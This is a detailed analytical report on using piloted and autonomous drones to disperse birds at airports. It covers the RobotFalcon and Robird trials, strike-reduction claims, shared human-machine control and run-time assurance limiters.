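Brussels Airport tried a different type of drone in September 2021 without closing to traffic. The Belgian air traffic control company, skeyes (2021), announced that the telecoms company Citymesh would operate a drone to find and monitor birds and, if necessary, drive them off. An onboard speaker played the calls of birds of prey. The drone flew only between take-offs and landings, at a safe distance from aircraft, while the control tower and the airport's operations centre coordinated the flights. The airport wanted to know whether the drone could help its bird control staff, especially in places hard to reach by car.

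skeyes' *Projects* calls the outcome "very positive" but gives no count of birds moved or flights completed. The test therefore supports a claim about coordination, that a drone can work at a busy airport without disrupting it. It says little about how well the drone moved birds, and neither skeyes account says how much of the flying was manual.

An earlier trial at the same airport may be more relevant to the supply of pilots. In April 2021, a pilot 100 kilometres away flew a drone over Brussels Airport through a 5G link, according to DroneXL's *Speaker drone chases birds away at Brussels Airport* (2021). The flight tested inspection and surveillance, not bird control. If remote piloting worked for bird control, one skilled pilot could serve several airports in turn, but would have to judge flocks through a camera and depend on the link.

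### The RobotFalcon trials

The most careful of these tests of piloted dispersal took place on farmland around Workum in the Netherlands. *Deterrence of birds with an artificial predator, the RobotFalcon* (Storms, Carere and colleagues, 2022) compared an artificial falcon with an ordinary drone and with no disturbance. RobotFalcon, a different machine from Robird, weighs 245 grams, has a 70-centimetre wingspan and flies with two propellers and fixed wings, which makes it easier to steer.

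A human pilot steered the robotic falcon at all times. Two certified operators took turns, using the view from a camera on the falcon's head. One of them, Robert Musters, had developed the machine and is a co-author of the paper. Each team consisted of the pilot, a coordinator, and someone to film from the ground.

The team worked on 34 days between February and November 2019, skipping the breeding season. It targeted flocks of gulls, lapwings, starlings and corvids (here jackdaws, rooks and crows) on the ground. A quarter of the experiments, chosen at random, began with the team watching the birds for ten minutes without disturbing them. The team then chose at random whether to fly RobotFalcon or a DJI Mavic Pro, a small commercial drone. The pilot approached in a straight line until the birds took off, then chased them and sometimes dived into the flock. A chase succeeded if the birds flew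 more than a kilometre away.

| Treatment | Flocks | Time until half the fields were clear | Fields clear within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobotFalcon | 54 | 70 seconds | 100% |
| Ordinary drone | 56 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| No disturbance | 26 | not reached in 5 minutes | 15% |

Birds chased by the ordinary drone also landed again more often, an average of 2.6 times per hunt compared with 0.2 for RobotFalcon. RobotFalcon cleared corvids and gulls faster than the ordinary drone did, but the two were equally fast with starlings.

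The team succeeded with all 54 flocks, which is impressive, but the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5 percent. The team also avoided rain and strong wind, and did not test geese or herons, which it thought might need a larger artificial predator.

Storms and colleagues compared the RobotFalcon with conventional methods, using records of those methods from 2001 to 2016 at Leeuwarden, a Dutch military airbase. Starlings and lapwings stayed away for a median of four hours after a RobotFalcon flight. After distress calls at the airbase, the median was 1.8 hours for starlings and 1.1 hours for lapwings. Gulls stayed away for a median of 3 hours after a RobotFalcon flight and 1.5 hours after distress calls. Corvids came back after about an hour in either case.

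This comparison is weaker than the one with the drone because both the places and the years differ. The researchers consider it conservative because the birds returned sooner to the airbase even though it manages its land to be unattractive to them. But they write that they checked the fields for up to 120 minutes after a flight, so medians of three and four hours must come from longer observation that the paper does not describe, or from extrapolation.

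To test for habituation, the team measured how far away RobotFalcon was when a flock took off. That distance should have shrunk if the birds were getting used to it, but it did not change for any of the species over three months of fieldwork. However, the researchers could not follow individual birds, so they may have been scaring newcomers each day. Storms told CNN that the method remained effective either way, and advised airports to use it alongside their existing methods. Habituation is more of a concern at an airport with a resident flock, because the same birds would see the falcon every week.

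### Were the pilots responsible?

The Workum trials show that piloted dispersal can work very well, but they cannot show that a pilot does better than an algorithm, because people steered both machines. The gap between 100 and 80 percent reflects a difference between the devices, perhaps the falcon's shape, coloring or size. An algorithm steering RobotFalcon might have done just as well, or might have failed to disperse half the flocks.

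In the paper, accounting for which pilot was flying never changed the statistical results. This is some evidence that hand-flown drones don't give erratic results. But there were only two pilots, both certified, and one of them had developed the drone, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary airport employee would perform.

The second favors automation. The team wanted each approach to be either above or below 50 metres, but the pilots had limited information about their altitude. Their heights varied so much that the team dropped the two categories from its analysis. Above 50 metres, the pilots could not see birds on the ground. Chung's objection to piloted drones predicts errors like these. A better altitude display would probably have helped, so the equipment was partly at fault.

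The errors did not spoil the results because they do not stop a flock from dispersing. Diving into a flock was part of the method at Workum, though it would ruin an attempt at herding. *A robotic falcon induces similar collective escape responses in different bird species* (Storms, Carere and colleagues, 2024) is a separate study of how flocks escape such attacks. Aerium's crews say they herd birds as well as chase them, but Aerium has not published how many flocks its pilots have moved intact.

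### Where the 75 percent comes from

Promotional accounts of Robird often say that it cuts birds or bird strikes by around three-quarters. These figures come from the companies involved and do not all measure the same thing. Clear Flight Solutions promises a 75 percent lower risk of strikes in its project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research. ASME's *Flying “Robirds” Increase Safety at Airports* says that tests show up to 75 percent fewer pest birds, but does not identify the tests.

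*Drones for bird hazard control at Southampton Airport* reports 74 percent fewer bird strikes than in "previous years", with an average of 40 minutes' flying a day. Its publisher, Ferrovial, is an infrastructure company that lists the airport among its projects. The paper gives no strike counts, but it says that airports like Southampton have at least one strike a week outside the migration seasons. At that rate, there would normally be about nine strikes in a two-month trial, and a 74 percent drop would leave two or three. The weather or a change in the number of migrating birds could account for some of that difference of six or seven strikes.

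The best documented figure comes from Grand Forks, North Dakota, where Aerium and Clear Flight Solutions flew Robird and other drones over wastewater ponds next to the international airport in the autumn of 2018. Aerium Analytics announced 71 percent fewer strikes during the operation than in the same period of 2017. The company's own slides, Aerium Analytics' *Efficacy of Robotic Falcons as a Bird Strike Reduction Tool* (2024), allow a closer look:

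| Strikes at Grand Forks | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species the size of a gull or larger | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Smaller species | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Unknown species | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 27 | 17 |

Strikes with large birds fell by 78 percent from 2017 to 2018, but total strikes fell by only 37 percent and had already dropped the year before, without the drones. The 2018 figures include the months before the drones began flying in autumn, so some of the improvement may have come before the flights. The 71 percent figure covers a shorter period and must be based on few strikes; for example, a fall from seven to two would produce it. The slides call the work "not a scientific study" and list imprecise strike reporting among its limitations.

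The company has published larger figures with less detail. Aerium Analytics' *Drone solutions for Airports and Aviation* claims a 77 percent reduction in large-bird strikes at partner airports in 2021 but does not explain how it was measured. Zoldi (2022), in *It's Takes a Bird to Stop a Bird*, relays a figure of up to 80 percent. Aerium Analytics' *RoBird™ leads a new era of safe, humane, and effective bird control* claims more than 10,000 flights without trouble. If an outside body could confirm it, that would be a strong safety record by a regulator's standard of reliability, but it would not show how often the birds left.

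### Newer results from Grand Forks

Researchers who don't sell drones have since worked at the same ponds. The FAA is funding a two-year study there, according to its *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Wildlife Hazard Management*. *Assessing the effectiveness of applying UAS hazing near a U.S. Part139 airport* (Prichard, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) presents results from flights with ordinary quadrotors. A team of pilots flew for ten minutes at a time and surveyed the birds before and after each flight.

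Flights aimed at particular groups reduced the presence of every type of bird except coots and grebes. What the team calls barrier flights immediately reduced the presence of gulls and diving ducks, but there was no evidence that they stopped birds from roosting overnight. Over 24 hours, the results depended on the species. Pelican numbers fell after drone flights and rose when there were none. Gull numbers did the opposite, and the researchers ask whether the drones were attracting them.

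The gull result casts doubt on the claim that pilots can judge birds' behaviour. A pilot who watched the gulls leave during a ten-minute flight would reasonably conclude that the flight had worked. Only repeated counts showed that there were more gulls afterwards. The result does not directly contradict Aerium's report that the number of gulls at the ponds fell from 6,000 to 200 in 2018, since Aerium also used a falcon-shaped drone. But that decline happened in autumn, when many gulls leave North Dakota anyway.

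An average of 2.4 aircraft passed overhead during the drone flights at Grand Forks, which also shows why crews need an observer. Aerium Analytics' most recent announced results for Robird, in *AERIUM and Hort Innovation Trials Demonstrate Breakthrough in Bird Management with RoBird™*, come from Australian almond orchards, so they don't show how a crew copes with that kind of traffic.

### Hours, skills and money

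Birds are a hazard even when no crew is working. Aerium's slides group 42 strikes at Edmonton in 2018 by what its crew was doing. Four happened during active hazing, four while the crew was in the office or in transit, and 34 when it was not operating. These counts alone do not show that the crew kept birds away, because the slides do not give its working hours. If the crew was on duty for 40 hours of a 168-hour week, it was there 24 percent of the time, and 19 percent of the strikes happened during those hours. On those assumptions, the crew's presence made little difference, although a fair calculation would also need the number of aircraft movements in each period.

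Night work is more demanding. *Investigating Nocturnal UAS Flights in an Applied Context* (Pfeiffer, Pullins and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt in 2021 to stop gulls from nesting on roofs in Ohio and Chicago. Pilots were to fly for 15 minutes at least once an hour from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., on ten nights out of fourteen, which is about an hour and a half of flying per five-hour shift. Most of the gulls they found left on the first flight and stayed away until morning, but the number of nests did not fall significantly. Once, the drone moved 130 gulls to the roof next door. Repeating such shifts all season would raise the risk of fatigue, which the study did not measure.

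Weather stopped many of the flights. Pfeiffer and colleagues could fly on only 57 percent of nights at one site and 43 percent at the other. At Grand Forks, Prichard and colleagues cancelled 26 percent of their planned daily operations, 83 percent of them because of weather. Rain and wind would also ground an autonomous drone of the same design, so this is a limit of small drones more than of pilots. Scheduling problems caused 11 percent of the cancellations, or about 3 percent of all planned operations. An autonomous drone kept ready at the site could avoid some of those, and could also fly in a dry half hour after a crew had cancelled.

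The need for people skilled in both flying drones and managing birds is a further constraint. Mogens Hansen, a specialist in preventing wildlife hazards, told AIN that bird control staff should fly the drones themselves because outside companies lack the necessary expertise. Edmonton instead hired a drone company that trained its pilots in bird behavior. At an airport with staff turnover like Incheon's, much of the training would be wasted. Searing expected drones to be limited to special cases, such as waterfowl on ponds, because of the time and money needed to get permits and become proficient.

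Little public information is available on cost. The radio station KNOX reported that Grand Forks planned to pay a drone company no more than $60,000 for daily bird control over one spring and summer. That is probably less than a full-time crew would cost all year, but it covers one site for two seasons. Without a comparable price for an autonomous system, including its sensors, maintenance and any human supervision, no one can say how much automation would save.

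Others doubt that piloted drones are practical. Aberystwyth University's *Robotic options for deterring birds* concludes that RobotFalcon would probably not be useful in practice, because it needs a professional pilot, has a 15-minute battery and cannot fly in rain or strong wind. *An analysis of farmers' experiences with deterrence methods*, a study of goose damage to Danish crops, finds that drones do not yet meet farmers' needs and that their main promise is future autonomous flight, which would cut labor costs. This finding applies only partly to airports, which can justify spending more than farmers because they are protecting passengers.

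### Why Robird's makers want to automate it

The companies behind Robird see the pilot as temporary. Nico Nijenhuis, co-founder of Clear Flight Solutions, told ASME that "the human aspect also remains crucial", but said the company eventually wanted Robird to find and chase birds by itself. Zoldi reported in 2022 that Aerium's pilots flew Robird manually and that the company was aiming for fully autonomous flocks.

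Nijenhuis's reason for keeping the pilot was that Robird could not yet avoid other aircraft by itself. In his example, a Robird flies at 80 kilometres an hour towards a helicopter doing 180. They would approach each other at about 72 metres a second, so an observer who spotted the helicopter 2 kilometres away would have less than half a minute to warn the pilot. To do without the observer, Robird would have to detect the helicopter, decide how to avoid it and carry out the manoeuvre. Nijenhuis said that no available combination of sensors and computers could do this within the 750-gram weight limit. A larger quadrotor can carry more equipment, and an airport's own radar could supply some of the information from the ground, so his objection applies mainly to small drones that have to look and fly like a falcon.

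## The case for sharing control between pilot and machine

Moving birds with a drone involves detecting them, deciding whether to launch, choosing which way to push the flock, holding the right distance, avoiding aircraft and breaking off if the flight goes wrong. The same pilot or machine need not do all of these tasks, and advocates of shared control ask who should do each one. Chung's complaint about pilots concerns distance, while the crews at Edmonton and Southampton relied on people mostly to read the birds and the traffic, so Chung and the crews could both be right.

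### Six tasks with different deadlines

Radar and cameras can monitor the sky around an airport day and night, which no bird control team can do. They are worse at predicting what birds will do next, which Edmonton's crews had to do with ducks on ponds. It would be sensible to have the machine raise the alarm and a person interpret it.

The decision to launch depends on facts that the tower and the bird control staff already have, such as whether an airliner is about to land. It can usually wait a few seconds. But with a 4-kilometre detection radius, staff may have only about a minute to check the alarm, call the tower and get the drone to the flock. A person could make part of the decision in advance, for example by authorising a launch at any flock approaching from the east when no aircraft is due within five minutes.

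An algorithm can calculate which side of the protected zone needs the smaller turn. But it will not rule out a turn that leads over a second runway or onto a neighbour's roof unless someone has marked those places on its map as ones to avoid. A person can choose the side and let the machine calculate the waypoints.

The case for automation is strongest when a drone must keep its distance from birds. A drone facing egrets may have only about a second to react, which is too short for pilot and machine to coordinate. A pilot may still do better when the tracking fails but the flock is in plain view.

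To keep a drone clear of aircraft, software can easily enforce a boundary around the runway and approach paths, which do not move. Avoiding a helicopter that arrives unannounced is harder, and for that the airport would want both an observer with a radio and whatever sensors the drone can carry.

The safest rule for aborting is that either the pilot or the machine can end an engagement and neither can overrule the other. Suppose each misses 10 percent of dangerous situations. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss the same situation only 1 percent of the time. But if each also wrongly aborts 5 percent of harmless engagements, together they abort nearly 10 percent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since fog can blind the pilot and the camera at the same time.

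Under this division of control, the pilot makes the slower decisions, which depend on knowledge of the airport, and the machine makes the fast corrections. This resembles the motion-primitive arrangement but adds an automatic safety limit.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the best-known early attempt to divide work this way, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which considered which jobs in air traffic control should go to people and which to machines. Its comparison, which became known as Fitts's list, broadly favors people for perception, judgement and adapting to surprises, and machines for speed, steady force and precise repetition. By these criteria, a machine is well suited to holding a drone's distance from a flock, and a person to deciding whether the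 flock is worth chasing.

The list's compilers did not intend it to be permanent and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Recognising a gull in a picture, for example, was once a job only for people, but can now reasonably be given to software. The report's foreword also raised the possibility that people are very poor at monitoring machines and that machines should therefore do the monitoring, but it left the question to research.

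*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and each stage can be set anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. An airport might automate detection and distance-holding almost completely but leave the choice of direction to a person. Two drones called "semi-autonomous" could therefore divide the work between pilot and machine in opposite ways.

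The framework's first criteria for dividing control are the effects on the pilot: workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The next are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision. An airport could easily overlook loss of skill. A pilot who has selected manoeuvres from a menu for two years may fly poorly by hand if the menu stops working.

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which part of a job goes to the person and which to the robot. Twenty-six people used a tool on a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a surface, under all four ways of dividing positioning and pressing between person and robot. When the person positioned the tool and the robot pressed, they wore away less undamaged surface than with the roles reversed. Participants also felt less frustrated and more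 in control. Two arrangements with the same amount of automation can therefore give different results, though grinding a surface is too different from herding geese for the experiment to show which part of the job a drone pilot should keep.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject lists that divide tasks between people and machines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) In their view, automating a task also changes the work left to people and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the better question is how to make people and machines "get along together". Parasuraman and colleagues accept part of this, writing that automation "can impose new coordination demands on the human operator".

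A 2021 crash in North Dakota illustrates the problem. According to Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, the ground workstation controlling a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance drone, locked up after 14 hours of flight. The aircraft was programmed to fly home by itself, but the pilot did not cut the ground link, and it arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Investigators found that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link. That step was needed only because control had to pass between pilot and machine, which would not have happened if either had flown the whole flight.

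Sharing control of a bird drone would create smaller jobs of the same kind. The pilot would have to know which manoeuvre the drone was flying, notice if it had locked onto the wrong flock, and remember who was in control after an interruption. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, another human factors researcher, that models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. These concerns don't refute the case for dividing the tasks, but an airport should test the pilot and the machine together, because good results from each alone would not guarantee that they work well together.

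### The virtual-reality herding experiment

Yadav and colleagues ran the most direct test of shared control in herding, using virtual reality. Twenty-four people, recruited mainly at a university, steered a helper robot around 25 simulated animals and tried to drive them into a pen. The animals followed rules much like those of the birds in the Caltech model.

Each participant used two interfaces. With the joystick, they controlled the robot's direction and speed continuously. With motion primitives, they pressed a button to choose one of a few manoeuvres adapted from shepherds' commands to dogs: flank left, flank right, drive and stop. The robot then carried out that manoeuvre until the participant chose another.

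The software drew the tightest outline around the flock and calculated its centre C and the distance R from the centre to the farthest corner of the outline. For "drive", it sent the robot to the point

P = C − (R + d) û

where û is a direction of length 1 pointing from the flock to the pen and d is a clearance. This put the robot behind the flock and outside its edge. The flank commands moved it around a circle of similar size. As the flock moved, the software kept updating the target, so the participants no longer had to judge the distance themselves.

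For each interface, participants practiced once with a pen twice the normal size, then did two scored trials, one with a tight flock and one with a loose flock. Every trial lasted 90 seconds. The researchers varied the order of the interfaces and flocks so that practice would not favor either interface.

| Measure | Joystick | Motion primitives |
|---|---|---|
| Animals penned, out of 25 | about 10 | about 20 |
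| Workload on a 21-point scale | 11.87 | 9.66 |
| Participants who preferred it | 10 | 14 |

The difference in score is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Participants' ratings of their own workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, fell by about a fifth. Preferences were much closer than the scores. Some people who penned fewer animals with the joystick evidently still liked being in control, and one said so.

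Participants did better with tight flocks on both interfaces. The advantage of motion primitives did not differ significantly between loose and tight flocks (p = 0.133), although the researchers had expected them to help most with loose ones. The researchers still suggest that the primitives made performance more robust and mattered most when the flock was loose, but the statistics do not support that. With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a real difference, especially if good scores with tight flocks were already close to the maximum of 25.

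When asked about their ideal controls, 14 participants suggested combining motion primitives with direct steering. One liked the automatic manoeuvres but sometimes found the robot's arcs around the flock too tight, and wanted a button to adjust them. The software produced these tight arcs, which would be aggressive around real birds.

### What the experiment leaves open

The study had no fully autonomous arm, so it cannot show that the person contributed anything useful. The software had the pen's location. The "drive" command always pushed the flock towards the pen, and the flank commands moved the robot into position to do this. The participant mainly chose the order of the manoeuvres and when to change them. A short program that flanked until the robot was behind the flock and then drove might have penned 20 animals, or 25. The result supports letting the machine hold the distance, but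 a supporter of full autonomy could cite it just as readily.

None of the participants were trained drone pilots, and they had only 90 seconds to practice. Experienced pilots might have done much better with the joystick. The software also had a perfect view of every animal, which real radar and cameras would not provide. The participants' inexperience and the software's perfect view probably both exaggerate the advantage of motion primitives.

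The laboratory tests had no link delay, however, so they may understate the advantage of motion primitives when the pilot is 100 kilometres away, as in the Brussels inspection flight. A delayed picture makes continuous steering harder, whereas a drone that calculates its own manoeuvres could keep correcting its position while it waited for the next command.

The animals were also simulated. They moved on flat ground and could not climb or dive as birds can. They disappeared once they entered the pen, whereas a flock that has left an airport can come back.

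Two details of the software would need work before anyone used it on an airfield. Single stray animals pulled the calculated centre away from the main flock, so the researchers left groups of fewer than three out of the calculation. That is reasonable in a game, but two stray geese are a hazard to an airliner. The robot's circular path also suits round flocks better than long ones. With a clearance of 15 metres, the robot would circle a flock 60 metres long and 20 metres wide at 45 metres from its centre. That is 15 metres from the birds at either end but 35 metres from those along the sides, perhaps too far away to move them.

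### How run-time assurance works

The distance-holding software and the person who chooses the manoeuvres can both fail. Run-time assurance adds a simple, verified monitor that overrides either one when the aircraft nears a safety limit.

Fighter jets already use it. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the rescue to introduce the method, which for a bird drone would work roughly as follows:

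1. The main controller, whether a pilot or an algorithm, gives a command, such as flying towards the flock at 6 metres a second.
2. The monitor checks the drone's position and speed and works out whether the drone could still stay within its limit after obeying.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, a fallback manoeuvre replaces or modifies the command. The drone might brake, back away or turn.
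5. Once the drone is safely inside the limit again, the main controller can resume.

The fallback controller needs only to be simple, verified and able to keep or restore safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for learning-enabled systems in general. Because it does not have to herd birds well, it is far easier to check than a program that must predict how a flock of starlings will move.

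Verifying software can involve mathematical proof. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved that the monitors' code matched its specification, and used tests to check that it would not crash or use too much memory. The monitors only raised alerts, whereas run-time assurance must also take control.

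The monitor also has to act before the drone reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A pilot at 31 metres is obeying the rule, but may be closing too fast to avoid breaking it. The monitor therefore has to keep the drone within a smaller set of situations, those from which the fallback can still succeed.

### A limit around the birds

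Suppose the drone must stay at least d_min from the nearest bird. Let v be the speed at which the gap is closing, τ the delay before the fallback takes effect, a the drone's braking acceleration and e the largest error in the measured distance. The monitor has to intervene at

d_trigger = d_min + e + vτ + v²/(2a)

This example assumes a limit of 10 metres, roughly the distance at which the egrets dived, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 5 metres per second squared and perfect tracking. A drone closing at 4 metres per second can continue until it is 12.4 metres away. If egrets are flying straight at a hovering drone at 9 metres per second, the drone has to start backing away when they are about 20 metres away. A tracking error of 3 metres raises that distance to 23 metres.

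Based on these figures, the limit would leave most of the useful band of distances open to a drone that approached slowly. A fast approach would trigger the fallback near the point where the birds had only begun to react, so the drone might retreat just as it started to work. The monitor would in effect force the main controller to approach slowly, which the results of the egret flights also support.

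Backing away also fails if the birds are faster than the drone, as the loons were in the Korean flights. No monitor can guarantee a minimum distance from a faster bird that approaches the drone. It can at most guarantee that the drone does not close the gap itself, so the written limit should require only that.

A boundary around the runway is much easier to enforce, because it stays still and the drone can measure its own position far better than a bird's. A quadrotor can brake, but a falcon-shaped drone has to keep moving, so it must turn. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 80 kilometres an hour and a bank of 45 degrees, that is about 50 metres, the same distance the Edmonton crews kept from the runway edge. A drone flying straight at the runway would have to start turning about 50 metres before the boundary,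 or earlier to allow for delay.

The two limits can conflict. A drone between a flock and a runway may be unable to back away from the birds without crossing the boundary. The designer has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, and protecting aircraft should come first even if the flock scatters. If the scattered birds might enter an aircraft's path, it is better to keep the drone from getting between the flock and the runway.

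### Restraining a person or an algorithm

The monitor checks where the drone is and where it is going, regardless of who gave the command, so an airport could use the same limiter for a nervous trainee, an expert pilot or a herding algorithm. If the tracking were good enough, Chung's worry about pilots who fly too close would matter much less, because the limiter would hold pilots and algorithms to the same minimum distance.

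The best evidence for restraining people comes from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. In September 2024 they flew a limiter called Guardrails on a modified F-16. It blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_fallback

Here u is the command that reaches the aircraft, and λ rises from near 0, when the aircraft is well inside its limits, to 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. The fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees. Instructors told the pilot to try to break the limits by flying at a forbidden area or diving towards an altitude floor. Across 14 test points, Guardrails kept the aircraft out of the forbidden airspace and within its altitude limits. The forces on the pilot exceeded their limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded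 less precisely than the model.

When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. A drone that repeatedly advanced and retreated like this might frighten a flock of birds more than one that stayed still. Giving the fallback more authority would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control. Singletary and colleagues describe earlier outdoor tests in which the method stopped a human-flown quadrotor at a virtual wall from more than 100 kilometres an hour. They designed Guardrails to supervise AI pilots as well, but a person flew the aircraft in the F-16 tests.

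Other teams have tested algorithms. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three real flights in which an automatic controller tried to follow a straight line among nine cylinders standing in for trees and barrels. A safety filter pushed the quadrotor sideways around each obstacle in its way, then let it continue. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a similar set-up with moving obstacles, which makes it closer to avoiding a flock.

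Both teams flew in enclosed spaces where motion-capture cameras tracked the drone, 240 times a second in the first team's tests. No airport has a comparable system for tracking wild birds. The tests suggest that a boundary around a runway is practical now, but they provide much weaker support for a distance limit around a flock. They also used different aircraft and limiters, and none compared a person and an algorithm using the same limiter.

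### What the aviation standard asks for

The current industry standard for the method, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers drones of all sizes. It allows a person to be either the supervised function or the fallback. A pilot with a limiter and an algorithm with a pilot in reserve could therefore both fit the standard, although the second depends on how quickly the pilot can take over.

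*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the main parts of the standard, which they helped draft. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor watches for problems, a switch selects who or what is in control, and a recovery function carries out the fallback. Each part must meet the level of assurance that the supervised function would have needed by itself. For every condition in which the drone operates, there must be a monitor that can detect a problem and a fallback that can deal with it. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid flight in those conditions.

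One of their examples is a cargo drone that ends its flight if it breaches its boundary, to avoid coming down in a populated area. This fallback would be a poor choice beside a runway, where a fallen drone is debris in the path of the next aircraft. They also warn against returning control to the main controller too soon, because the system could then switch rapidly between it and the fallback.

A software boundary alone does not meet the standard. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let AI language models command drones, mostly in simulation, within an independent geofence that the models could not alter. No aircraft left its permitted zone in 110 trials designed to test the fence. But the researchers did not develop their monitor to an assurance level set by a formal safety assessment, and it mostly rejects bad commands instead of flying a recovery.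 That is not enough when a flock of birds is approaching, because a drone that hovers in place can still end up too close to them.

As of November 2026, aviation had no published standard for assuring AI itself. Ramos Silva and Burke report that the first was still a draft, limited to systems that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. This gap matters less for a herding algorithm like Caltech's, which is a fixed set of formulas, than for the software that finds the birds, which would probably use machine learning. Under ASTM's approach, a distance monitor could not use that software's output until something else had checked the birds' positions, whereas a runway boundary requires only a trustworthy position for the drone.

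## How aggression changes a flock's response, and how far flocks can be predicted

Chung's objection to piloted drones holds only if flying too aggressively scatters a flock. A distance limiter depends on this too, and also on someone knowing how close is too close. Field studies partly support the claim that aggressive flying scatters flocks, but they are much less useful for setting the distance, because even flocks of the same species can differ severalfold in how strongly they react to a drone.

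### Four numbers for aggression

To measure aggression, an airport needs the positions of the drone and the nearest bird, recorded several times a second. It can then calculate the minimum distance between them, the closing speed, the angle of approach and the time the drone spent inside R_agg.

Closing speed needs some care, because the birds contribute to it. If r̂ is the direction from the drone to the nearest bird, then

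closing speed = v_drone · r̂ − v_bird · r̂

If egrets fly straight at a hovering drone at 9 metres a second, the closing speed is 9 metres a second, all of it from the second term, the birds' own motion. Only the first term measures what the pilot or algorithm did, so it is the one to judge them by.

Minimum distance alone can mislead. A drone that comes within 8 metres of a flock for half a second gets the same score as one that stays at 8 metres for ten seconds, although the second puts the birds under pressure for twenty times as long. The birds' warning time depends on both distance and speed. A drone 40 metres away gives them ten seconds if it closes at 4 metres a second, but less than three at 15 metres a second.

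Field researchers rarely collect all four numbers. White, Duttenhefner and Klug (2025), in *Establishing protocols to apply repellents while hazing crop pests*, filmed blackbird flocks from a second drone overhead and used still frames to measure how close the working drone was when the birds took off. They could not log the working drone's path, height or speed once the chase began. Most of the available studies therefore compare styles of flying and give few exact distances.

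### Pursuit and flying nearby

Storms and colleagues analysed their videos of the Workum flights frame by frame to see how airborne flocks escaped. They sorted the pilots' flying into attacks (manoeuvres aimed at intercepting birds), pursuit without interception, and flying near the flock but not towards it. They then counted the birds' coordinated escapes, such as a turn of at least 90 degrees, a tightening of the flock or a split.

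The more of a chase the pilot spent in pursuit or attack, the more often the birds escaped together, except among corvids. This effect did not differ significantly between RobotFalcon and the ordinary drone, so it does not depend on looking like a falcon. Appearance mattered as well, though. Dividing the published counts by the total chase time gives these rough rates:

| Birds | Escapes per minute, RobotFalcon | Escapes per minute, ordinary drone |
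|---|---|---|
| Starlings | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| Lapwings | 8.1 | not tested |
| Corvids | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Gulls | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The ordinary drone's chases lasted almost twice as long on average as RobotFalcon's, and its chases of gulls lasted more than three minutes. Long chases probably included quiet stretches that lowered the rate of escapes. The team still found more escapes with RobotFalcon after accounting for flight length in its statistical model.

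The mix of responses was similar in all four groups of birds. When RobotFalcon chased them, flocks turned in 49 to 64 percent of their escapes, compacted in 20 to 27 percent and split in 10 to 12 percent. An average chase produced nearly 11 escapes, which implies about one split per chase. Some of the split flocks may have rejoined, but a drone that split its flock in a typical chase would be useless for herding.

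When the attacker dived into the flock, starlings burst outwards and then split more often than chance would predict, while gulls tended to turn together. There were too few chases of corvids and lapwings to analyse what followed an attack.

The pilots decided when to pursue, so this was not a controlled experiment on aggression. They may have pursued some flocks because those flocks were already breaking up. "Pursuit" also describes the drone's direction of flight but not its distance from the birds. The results are good evidence that flying at a flock provokes more escapes than flying past it, but they don't provide a value for R_agg.

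The height of the approach seems to matter mainly before take-off. In their earlier analysis, Storms and colleagues found that flocks on the ground took off sooner when RobotFalcon came in high. Once the birds were flying, height made no difference to how often they escaped. Birds may notice a high approach earlier without finding it more threatening. But the pilots brought RobotFalcon down to the flock's height almost as soon as the birds took off, so any effect would have been hard to detect in the later analysis.

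### Speed, angle, size and shape

White and colleagues came closest to directly comparing gentle and aggressive flight paths. Their pilots spent ten minutes flying a crop-spraying drone 1.5 metres across at each of 60 blackbird flocks in North Dakota sunflower fields and the surrounding cattail marshes. For half of the flocks, the pilot repeatedly cut through the middle to create chaos. The other flocks were approached along the edge, as the pilot tried to herd the birds towards the nearest way out.

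The choice of path made no detectable difference. Overall, 31 flocks left completely, 22 left in part and seven stayed. Among flocks that did not grow during the trial, the chaotic path reduced numbers by 53 percent on average and the herding path by 47 percent. Of the 31 flocks that left completely, 25 came back within 15 minutes.

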